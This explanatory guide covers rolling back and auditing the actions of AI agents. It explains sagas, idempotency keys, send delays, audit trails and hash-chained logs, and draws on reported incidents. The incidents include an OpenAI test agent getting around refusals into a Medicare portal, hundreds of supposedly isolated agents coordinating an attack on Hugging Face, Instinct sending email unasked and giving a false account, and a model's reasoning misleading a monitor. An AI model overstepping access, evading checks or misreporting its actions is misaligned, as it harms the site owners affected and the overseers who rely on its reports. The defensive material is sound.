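An owner like Ruth should keep a backup under a login the agent doesn't have, and try restoring it once before she needs it. If the agent reports that data is gone, or a screen shows no backups, she should ask the provider before believing it.

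### Three kinds of rollback

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three operations that people call rollback. *Internal-state rollback* reverts something the agent has stored, such as a fact in its memory. *Workflow rollback* compensates for a multi-step job that stopped partway. *External-effect rollback* undoes an effect outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion.

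Suppose Ruth's agent has wrongly noted that Tom gets a 20% discount. Deleting the note is internal-state rollback. If the agent is halfway through preparing Tom's invoices, cancelling the drafts and starting again is workflow rollback. But if it has already sent Tom a quote with the discount, deleting the note doesn't change the quote, and Tom may have accepted it.

To find that quote, Ruth needs to know which actions relied on the note. Ding and colleagues argue that every action should link to the stored records that justified it, so that a bad record leads to a limited list of things to repair. The agent has to save this link when it acts, because nobody can reliably add it later.

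The researchers searched four collections of papers, mostly from 2023 to 2026, and chose 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. They then recorded which operations each work dealt with:

| Operation | Works out of 435 |
|---|---|
| Retrieving stored information | 269 |
| Writing it | 200 |
| Auditing how the agent used it | 88 |
| Forgetting it | 66 |
| Rolling back | 27 |

The count of 27 works, about 6% of the total, combines all three kinds of rollback. Ding and colleagues call external-effect rollback "rarer still" and think 27 is almost certainly too high a count for that kind alone.

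These are counts of research papers, and the researchers call their collection a scoped map rather than a full census. Companies can build rollback without publishing a paper, so it may be more common in products than in this literature. The imbalance is still large, and products plausibly share it, because a demonstration of an agent that remembers things sells better than one of an agent that undoes its actions.

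In this classification, a deleted database is an external effect, yet Lemkin and Crane both got their data back because the outside service each of them used had kept a copy. Whether an owner can undo an external effect therefore depends mostly on what the outside service offers.

### What rewinding a conversation leaves in place

Many agent tools let a user go back to an earlier message and continue from there. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that removing the later messages from the model's input does not undo file changes or requests already sent to other services. The harness also has to reverse anything the agent wrote to its long-term memory, or a later conversation may bring back a note from the discarded messages.

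Traces of a discarded conversation can remain on the model's server, which may store intermediate calculations for text it has already processed to avoid repeating them. In an experiment that Shah and Kathrotia cite, calculations left over from an abandoned conversation changed the model's decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the discarded text was no longer in its input. Rebuilding the stored calculations fixed every case. The problem occurs only if the server keeps the old calculations after the user returns to an earlier point in the conversation, so Shah and Kathrotia expect it mainly in long sessions on such servers.

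Rewinding can also remove information that the harness still needs. Suppose Ruth approves a £60 charge to Tom, the agent makes it, and she then rewinds to a message before the charge. The conversation no longer shows that the agent used her approval. If the harness relies on the conversation to track approvals, the agent may charge Tom again on the same one. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want the harness to store each approval, and the number of times the agent has used it, where neither the agent nor a rewind can change them.

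A full rewind also erases any record of the deletion from the model's input, so the model could delete the database again. One system, AgentRewind, restores the earlier state but gives the model information from the failed attempt.

Shah and Kathrotia tested their own record-keeping on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained planted faults, including reused approvals and incomplete rollbacks. Their full records revealed 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone. The researchers knew in advance which faults the records had to reveal, so the 98.3% figure would probably be lower for faults in ordinary use. The low figure for tool logs is more informative, because it suggests that a list of what an agent did can easily miss a partial rollback.

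### Snapshots and staging buffers

A *snapshot* is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment. Because the software can store just the changes since the previous snapshot, it is practical to take one every few steps.

Restoring a database snapshot may not be enough to undo an agent's work. An agent repairing a website may also install programs, edit settings and start background processes. *StateFork* (2026), from the DAPLab research group at Columbia University, introduces two open-source programs that save and restore the whole computing environment. They also let an agent try two repairs from the same starting point and keep the better one.

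Restoring a snapshot discards good changes along with bad ones. If the agent damages Ruth's customer list at noon and she restores last night's copy, she loses the morning's bookings. She can keep them by copying only the old versions of the damaged records into the current list, but this is slower. Restoring her computer also doesn't remove emails the agent has already sent to Tom, because his inbox isn't part of the snapshot.

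With a *staging buffer*, the agent prepares actions that have effects outside the computer, such as e-mails, payments and deletions, and the harness carries them out only after a check. Railway's website handles changes to a project this way, applying them once the user has seen the full list and confirmed it. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which holding external actions for a check reduced irreversible mistakes.

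But an agent can't see the result of a staged action until the action runs. While a card payment waits in the buffer, nobody knows whether the bank will decline it, so the agent can't truthfully tell Tom that he has paid. Staging therefore works best for the last actions in a job, when no later step depends on their results.

### Idempotency keys for requests with an unknown result

If the connection drops during a payment, the agent may not know whether the charge went through. Trying again could charge the customer twice, and giving up could leave the recipient without a deposit. The same uncertainty can arise when the agent adds a delivery to a calendar.

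An *idempotency key* solves this if the payment service supports it. The key is a unique label for one intended action, such as `booking-2291-deposit`. The harness saves the key and sends it with the request. If no answer arrives, the harness resends the request with the same key. If the service has already made the charge, it returns the earlier result instead of charging Tom again. Otherwise, it makes the charge now.

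The harness must create the key and save it before the first attempt. If the model writes a new key for each attempt, the service treats the second request as a second purchase.

As a related safeguard, some workflow software saves the result of each completed step and, after a crash, returns the saved result instead of running the step again. AI Engineer (2025), a page from a software conference, gives the example of a charge that succeeds before a receipt fails to send. When the workflow restarts, it retries only the receipt. But if the software crashes after the charge succeeds and before the result is saved, the workflow has no record of the charge and will repeat it. The payment service still needs the key to recognise the repeat.

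Many services don't accept such keys. The agent should then check whether its first request worked before it tries again, for example by searching the calendar for the entry. This is less reliable than a key, because a slow first request can still take effect after the search.

### A booking that fails at the last step

Suppose Tom orders a new fuse box. Ruth's agent charges his card a £60 deposit, adds Thursday at three to her calendar, and e-mails him a confirmation. It then tries to order the fuse box from Marek, whose system shows that it is out of stock for two weeks, so Ruth can't do the job on Thursday.

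Programmers handle such jobs with a *saga*, in which every step has a matching compensation. When a step fails, the software runs the compensations for the completed steps, normally starting with the most recent. For this booking, the outcome looks like this:

| Step | After the failure | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Charge £60 | Compensated with a refund | Two lines on Tom's statement, perhaps some days without the money and a fee for Ruth |
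| Add the calendar entry | Reversed by deleting it | Nothing, unless somebody acted on it or the calendar sent an invitation |
| E-mail Tom | Stands, with a correction sent afterwards | Tom has read that Ruth is coming and may have taken the afternoon off |
| Order the fuse box | Never took effect | Nothing to undo |

Only the calendar entry can be fully undone, and even that is not certain. If another customer asked for Thursday at three while the entry existed, the agent turned her away, and deleting the entry frees the slot without undoing that refusal.

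Compensations usually run in reverse order, which doesn't quite suit this example because the agent would send the correction first and refund the card last. If the correction says "I've refunded your deposit" and the refund then fails, Tom has received a second false message. The agent could instead tell him at once that Thursday is off, and mention the money only after the payment service has accepted the refund. The refund needs its own idempotency key, and if it keeps failing, the harness should report it to Ruth.

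Changing the order of the steps helps more than improving the compensations. The agent could reserve the fuse box, ask Tom's bank to set aside £60 without collecting it, add the calendar entry, collect the money, and then send the e-mail. The stock problem would then appear before Tom had paid or heard anything. If Ruth takes five bookings a day and the part is out of stock for one in a hundred, the original order produces a false confirmation about once every 20 working days, and the new order avoids all of these. The e-mail may still fail after everything else has succeeded, but the harness can resend it or Ruth can phone Tom.

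### Why disclosure is the hard case

The deleted databases were restored because one copy had survived, but undoing a disclosure requires erasing every copy, including the reader's memory of it.

If the agent sends Marek the message about Ruth's declined card, Ruth may be able to delete it from the chat, but Marek could already have read it, seen it in a notification or forwarded it to his bookkeeper. His own agent may have saved it as a note about a customer. Even if he hasn't read it, a deletion notice might make him curious. Ruth should still delete the message quickly in case he hasn't seen it, but she should save a copy first so she knows exactly what he could have learned.

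How much she can repair depends on what leaked. She can replace a password or access token, as OpenClaw advised for its Telegram tokens, but not Tom's home address or a remark that he is late with his payments. She can ask a cooperative reader not to use what he learned, and she can warn Tom. Both steps are compensation and depend on somebody else's goodwill.

The same applies to most effects that work through a person's beliefs. A correction can tell Tom that Ruth isn't coming, but he will still remember the confirmation the next time her agent gives him a date. Shah and Kathrotia say that a harness can't roll back sent messages or forms submitted on live websites. They describe harnesses that evaluate such an action beforehand, for instance by having a model predict what the website will do. This reduces mistakes, but a prediction can be wrong, and the mistakes that remain still can't be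 reversed.

### What a delay before sending buys and costs

The harness can delay a finished message by holding it in a queue for a fixed time, during which someone can cancel it. Until that time runs out, the message exists only on Ruth's side, so deleting it removes it completely. A delay also gives a stop command time to arrive, which Yue's agent did not allow.

The length determines which mistakes anyone can catch:

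| Delay | What can catch a mistake | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | An owner who is watching the screen | Hardly any |
| 2 minutes | Automatic checks, or a failure later in the same job | A chat with ten replies takes 20 minutes longer |
| 1 hour | An owner who looks at her phone between jobs | Too slow for most questions about today |
| Until the next morning | An owner who reads the queue at breakfast | Useless for anything urgent |

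In the fuse box example, two minutes would probably have been enough. Marek's system would have reported the shortage while the confirmation e-mail was still in the queue, and the harness could have cancelled it. This only works if the harness has a record linking the e-mail to the failed job.

Delaying outgoing messages helps little unless a person or an automated check reviews the queue. Otherwise, a message to the wrong customer still goes out, just two minutes later. The agent also must not be able to empty the queue itself, and the harness should report the message to the model as "queued". If it reports "sent", the model may tell a customer in another chat that he already has his confirmation.

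A queued message, like an approved one, can become false while it waits, for instance if Ruth gives the slot it offers to someone else. The harness can reduce this risk by rechecking the calendar just before it releases the message. It can't easily check facts that aren't recorded anywhere, such as whether a seller is at home.

Deletions can usually wait much longer than messages, because nobody is waiting for them. Railway's 48-hour delay requires little more from its customers than some extra storage. The delay is a problem when someone wants the data gone. If Tom asks Ruth to erase his records, or she deletes a file because it contains a password, anyone who gets into her account during those 48 hours can still recover the data.

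## Missing and unread records: reconstructing what an agent did

When an agent writes to the wrong person or enters a system it shouldn't, someone has to find out exactly what it did. Some users of the assistant Instinct had little evidence beyond the agent's own account. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, detailed records existed, but nearly two months may have passed before anyone read them.

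### Instinct and the agent's own word

Instinct is a personal agent that takes instructions by chat message or phone call and uses its own computer and phone number to carry them out. It had more than 100,000 users by mid-September 2026, according to an estimate relayed in Al Bayan's *«إنستينكت».. مساعد شخصي ذكي أم حصان طروادة؟*. Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?* compared it with Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots and found that only Instinct gave no live view of the agent's browser, an "opaqueness" that made the reviewer nervous.

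The AI Incident Database's *Instinct* lists two complaints from August. Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that Instinct had sent a harmless e-mail from her account without checking with her. Spear Street Technology, the company behind Instinct, later said it had made changes to prevent some actions.

The other complaint came from Claire Vo, who founded an AI product company. She disconnected Instinct from her Google account at 11 a.m., and at 2 p.m. it sent her a summary of her e-mails. When she asked how, the agent answered that it had kept earlier messages to search later. An agent's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence by itself, but the dates support this one. The newest stored e-mail apparently predated the disconnection, and an agent that still had access would probably have picked up some of the mail from the three hours since.

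There was less to check in two cases from September, which Business Insider first reported. Instinct gave one user a false story about a login code. It showed another user a stranger's details. Instinct's founder called these a hallucination, meaning the model had made them up.

When a service sends an account owner an unexpected login code, she needs to know quickly whether her agent triggered it or a thief did. A log of the agent's login attempts, with the service and time of each, would usually answer that. If the log has an attempt at that service within a few seconds of the code, the agent was almost certainly responsible. If it has no such attempt, she should change her password, even if the agent says it triggered the code.

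For the stranger's details, the most useful record is the exact text the model received before it replied:

| Explanation | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| The model invented the details | Nothing similar in the input, and no real person who matches |
| The harness fetched another user's data | The details in the input, with the account they came from |
| The model had learnt the details in training | Nothing similar in the input, but a real person who matches |

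If the agent made the data up, that is embarrassing, but if the harness fetched another user's data, that user should be told about the leak. The founder is better placed than the agent to know which happened, because the company can check its own records, but he also has the most to lose if it was a leak. Meta went through its records with Matt Robb after the keyboard sale, which is more convincing than an announcement. That is harder here because the record that would prove a leak also contains the other user's data, so it would be better for an outside reviewer to read it than the user who complained.

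The OpenClaw owner whose mother-in-law received an unexplained pairing code was in a similar position and never found out which program had sent it. A log entry with the program, recipient and time would have shown this.

### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that operates Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, ran a website where researchers could look up aggregate statistics. In an internal OpenAI test, an agent assigned to research medical spending got into non-public parts of this site. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

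Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the access to 18 June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts it at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian Eastern Standard Time, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco. The later article draws on almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November after a senator's request. They make it possible to divide up the delay:

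| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal note of it, which existed by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that note to OpenAI's e-mail of 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the e-mail's arrival to the first time anybody at Services Australia looked at it | About 36 hours |
| From then until the agency took the site offline on 15 September | About four days |

OpenAI attributed its part of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*). That could account for a few days, but it is a poor reason for waiting a month to tell an agency that its website had an opening others could have used too. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, more or less conceded this to a parliamentary inquiry in October, saying the company had learnt that it is "better to inform even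 with partial information" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

The e-mail went to an address where members of the public can report security problems, which staff checked once a day. The prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until 19 September, and the public learnt of it on 24 September. OpenAI did not cause all of the delay. In one of the released messages, the agency's security chief planned to seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything "without mutual agreement".

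Both OpenAI and Services Australia had records, but nobody at either organisation seems to have noticed anything in June. OpenAI found the access later in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so a transcript or something close to it must have survived. After OpenAI's e-mail, Services Australia staff went through their own logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI reported. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the e-mail. He had an interest in saying so, since it makes OpenAI's late notice look more valuable. But even with the e-mail, the agency needed help to confirm the problem from its penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking a system with permission.

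Two sets of records are useful because investigators can check one against the other. OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in. The agent had read parts of the site's program files and settings, and had created a small test file. Services Australia could compare OpenAI's account with its own logs, as far as those logs went. With only OpenAI's account, it would have been in much the same position as the Instinct user.

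The early official statements also show why a record should include failed attempts. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the agent's dealings with three other government sites, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's, appeared "entirely normal" and to have involved only public information. According to the November timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Institute before it turned to Medicare. Marles may have been right about what the agent obtained, but an agent that tries to get around a refusal is not behaving normally. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state websites, some of it non-public.

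### How the Hugging Face attack differed

Agents attacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that they were probably its own. The victim therefore noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, the reverse of what happened with Medicare.

Scale probably explains part of the difference. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hundreds of agents working over three days are much easier to notice than one agent working for an hour before dawn. Hugging Face presumably also watches its live systems more closely than a government agency watches an ageing statistics page.

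METR could count the messages and study the agents' reasoning, so OpenAI's records were evidently detailed, but nobody at OpenAI had discovered the attack from them before Hugging Face announced it. The disclosure then prompted further searches. OpenAI began a wider review of misaligned activity after the July attack and found the Medicare access, and the resulting e-mail prompted Services Australia to check its own logs.

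This gives victims a practical reason to publish what they find, even when they can't name the attacker. The arrangement is also fragile, because if Hugging Face had missed the July attack, OpenAI might not have started the review that found the June one.

### What "Auditable Agents" asks for

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, April 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. *Accountability* is the ability to determine whether an agent followed the rules and who was responsible if it didn't. A system has *auditability* if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence to determine this. *Auditing* is the work of examining that evidence. By these definitions, the Medicare agent may have been fairly auditable all along, even though nobody audited it for weeks.

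Their main claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is close to true by definition, since they define accountability as something an auditor determines from evidence. In ordinary life, people can be answerable without good records. If Ruth's agent promises Tom a price, a court might hold her to it even if she doesn't know why the agent made the promise. But without a record, she can't learn whether the model, the harness or a badly worded instruction was at fault, so she can't prevent another such promise.

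The paper lists five things an audit needs to establish: what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. In one of its examples, an agent queries customer records and then sends an e-mail, and the log records only those two actions. It leaves out that a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the e-mail, that the agent changed the text, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without that context, an auditor can't tell a routine e-mail from an attempt to get around the check.

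Some questions can't be answered if the log lacks a particular field. Suppose Ruth's rule is that the agent needs her approval for any quote above £500. If the harness doesn't record approvals, she can't tell from the log whether the agent kept the rule, however many quotes it contains. Nian and colleagues treat "undecidable" as a third possible verdict, beside "comply" and "violate". They also prove the general point, which they call "not a deep result". An owner should therefore write down her rules before she decides what to log.

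The paper reports 617 security findings across six prominent open-source projects, as a sign that many systems lack even the basic security on which auditing depends. This supports the argument only indirectly, because a security finding is not the same as a missing record. In another test, software that checked each action before it ran and wrote a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is too short for anyone to notice. Further experiments recovered some information about responsibility when the ordinary logs were missing. That is encouraging for investigators, but such partial information would be a weak basis for blaming anyone.

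Nian and colleagues also propose an *Auditability Card*, a short report about an agent system, based on the "model cards" that developers use to describe their models. Someone could use these cards to compare Instinct with OpenClaw before connecting a mailbox to either. The cards would have to give actual figures, because the paper's formal definition of auditability lets each deployment choose its own thresholds, and a company could set them low enough to call almost any system auditable.

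### What the harness should write down, and when

For a small business, a usable audit trail can be quite short. When Ruth's agent sends Tom a quote, the harness could record the following:

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time and run number | 10:02:11, run 318 | Which job did this belong to? |
| Origin | Tom, through WhatsApp | Who or what set the agent off? |
| Action | Send to Tom: "The new fuse box costs £480" | What exactly did the agent try to do? |
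| Approval | None needed below £500 | Did anybody have to agree, and did they? |
| Earlier attempts | One, blocked because of a wrong recipient | Was this the first try? |
| Versions | Model, harness and setup prompt in use | Did an update change the agent's behaviour? |
| Result | WhatsApp accepted the message | Did it happen? |

If a scheduled job started the run, or a subagent asked for the message, the entry should link back to whatever started that job or subagent. Otherwise Ruth can learn which program sent the message but not why.

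The harness should write most of these fields before it acts and add the result afterwards as a separate entry. If it writes only after the action, a crash between sending and logging leaves a message on Tom's phone and no record of it for Ruth. If it writes only beforehand, the log will list messages that were never sent.

When a log holds both an intent and a result for each action, an intent without a result marks an action that somebody still has to check. A result without an intent is more alarming, because it suggests that a program bypassed the normal route or that someone removed an entry. Nian and colleagues write that current logs often don't show whether a step never took place or nobody recorded it, and they suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase.

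The harness, not the model, has to write these entries. The model can add a useful note about its reasons, but the note should go in a separate field marked as the model's claim. An auditor should read the actions before the note, because Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor.

### Storage the agent cannot alter

An agent that can run any command on Ruth's computer can also edit a log file there. It might destroy records without any bad motive, for example by deleting old logs when told to free some disk space. The harness should therefore send each log entry to a separate account or machine that accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent change old ones. Records held by outside companies, such as a mail provider's "sent" folder, also help if the agent's login can't delete them.

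*Hash chaining* makes later changes visible. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and finding a second text with the same hash is practically impossible. In a chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from its content together with the hash of the entry before:

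*hash of entry n = H(content of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)*

Here *H* stands for the hash function. Real hashes are much longer than the invented four-character ones in this example:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11, intent: send Tom "The new fuse box costs £480" | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:02:12, result: WhatsApp accepted the message | 7c1e | b940 |
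| 3 | 10:15:40, intent: add Tom to Thursday at three | b940 | 2af3 |

Suppose somebody later changes £480 to £380 in the first entry. Its hash is now, say, e05d, but the second entry still contains 7c1e, so a program that checks the chain finds the mismatch. To hide the change, the forger has to put e05d into the second entry. That changes the second entry's hash, which no longer matches the one stored in the third.

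A forger with full access to the file can recalculate all the remaining hashes. The chain would then be consistent, but its last hash would no longer be 2af3. If the harness sends the latest hash to Ruth's phone every evening, she can spot the difference. The copy on her phone also lets her detect if someone simply deletes the third entry. That deletion leaves a valid chain of two entries, and only someone who knows that the chain once ended in 2af3 can tell that anything is missing.

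Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels: none, append-only storage, hash chaining, and digital signatures. Signatures let an outsider verify the record without relying on the system that made it. Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Ruth can probably do without signatures, since she mainly needs to convince herself. They would be more useful to Instinct's founder if he wanted outsiders to believe his explanation, but the company would need to have signed the entries when it made them.

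None of these levels ensures that an entry is accurate. If a faulty harness records "sent to Tom" when the message went to Marek, the chain preserves the error.

### Secrets in the log, small users and unread entries

A log that can settle a dispute contains Tom's address, the price he paid and perhaps his complaints about his landlord. Thieves may want that information, and people may want it deleted. Vo, for example, complained that Instinct had kept copies. Under a privacy policy that Instinct updated on 17 November, when a user disconnects Google Workspace, the company stops using and keeping data it got directly from that service, unless the law requires otherwise. Al Bayan reports that older data from other services may remain, including anything that has entered the chat history, and that the user has to ask separately for its deletion.

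Leaving out sensitive fields protects people but makes some questions impossible to answer. A better compromise is to keep the text of each message in a separate, encrypted store and put only its hash in the chain. If Tom asks Ruth to erase his data, she can delete the text and the chain can still be verified. The harness has to add random characters to the text before hashing it, and delete them along with the text. Otherwise anyone could work out a price by hashing the same sentence with every amount from £1 to £1,000 and looking for a match. Passwords and access tokens should not be stored in either place.

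Logging does burden small users, mainly because somebody has to set it up. The storage needed is small. If Ruth's agent takes 200 actions a day and each produces two entries of two kilobytes, the log grows by about 300 megabytes a year, less than many phones hold in photos. But few electricians will build a separate log server, so the software's maker has to supply one by default. For a hosted service such as Instinct, the company has to provide the log, because only the company can record what its computers do.

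The most serious of these objections is that nobody reads logs, and the Medicare case supports it. Reading everything later is possible but expensive. OpenAI said in October that its models were helping it review around 50 petabytes of data, using about 7,000 dedicated processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. By then it had told over 100 organisations about incidents.

Automatic alarms take less work. A program can search for a series of refusals followed by a success on the same site, which is the pattern the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described in the Medicare access. He said the site had repeatedly refused the agent access before the agent "found a way around those blocks". Many of the hits would be harmless, such as when an agent mistypes an address and then corrects it.

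The false alarm rate people can tolerate depends on the number of runs. If a rule wrongly flags one run in 10,000, a billion runs produce 100,000 false alarms. Checking them at ten minutes each would take eight people about a year. With 50 tasks a day, Ruth would get a false alarm roughly every 200 days. So the objection is much weaker for a small business than for an AI company, as long as software does the searching. An alert for any message to a new recipient would produce more false alarms, but she could glance at them between jobs.

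An alarm also has to reach somebody who will act on it. OpenAI's e-mail to Services Australia was a kind of alarm, but it sat in an inbox for a day and a half.

### What makers disclose and what the law requires

Buyers can learn little in advance about an agent's logs and stop controls. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic study of 30 widely used agents, found that most developers publish little about safety. For many business agents, the public documents didn't make clear whether a customer can follow the individual steps of a run, and some autonomous agents had no documented way to stop them. The index covers only what companies disclose, so an agent may have a log or a stop button that its maker never described.

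The European Union's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. Article 12 requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This duty falls first on the *provider*, who develops the system or sells it under its own name. Providers and *deployers*, the organisations and professionals who use the system, must keep the logs they control for at least six months in most cases. Deployers must also monitor how the system operates, which comes close to a duty to read the log.

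Ruth's booking agent would probably not count as high-risk. If she let it choose between applicants for an apprenticeship, it probably would, and she would be a deployer. People who use an agent purely for private purposes do not have a deployer's duties. The Act also exempts most testing before a product reaches the market, so it probably wouldn't cover an internal evaluation like the one in the Medicare case, even in Europe.

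These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. Australia is considering a different duty, mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome. Such a rule could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's internal note and its email, but not the 54 days before the note.

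The six-month minimum may also be too short. It would have covered the Medicare access, which OpenAI had documented within eight weeks. But Anthropic, searching the records of its misconfigured evaluations, did not find a January incident until September. A company that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had the records of that incident.
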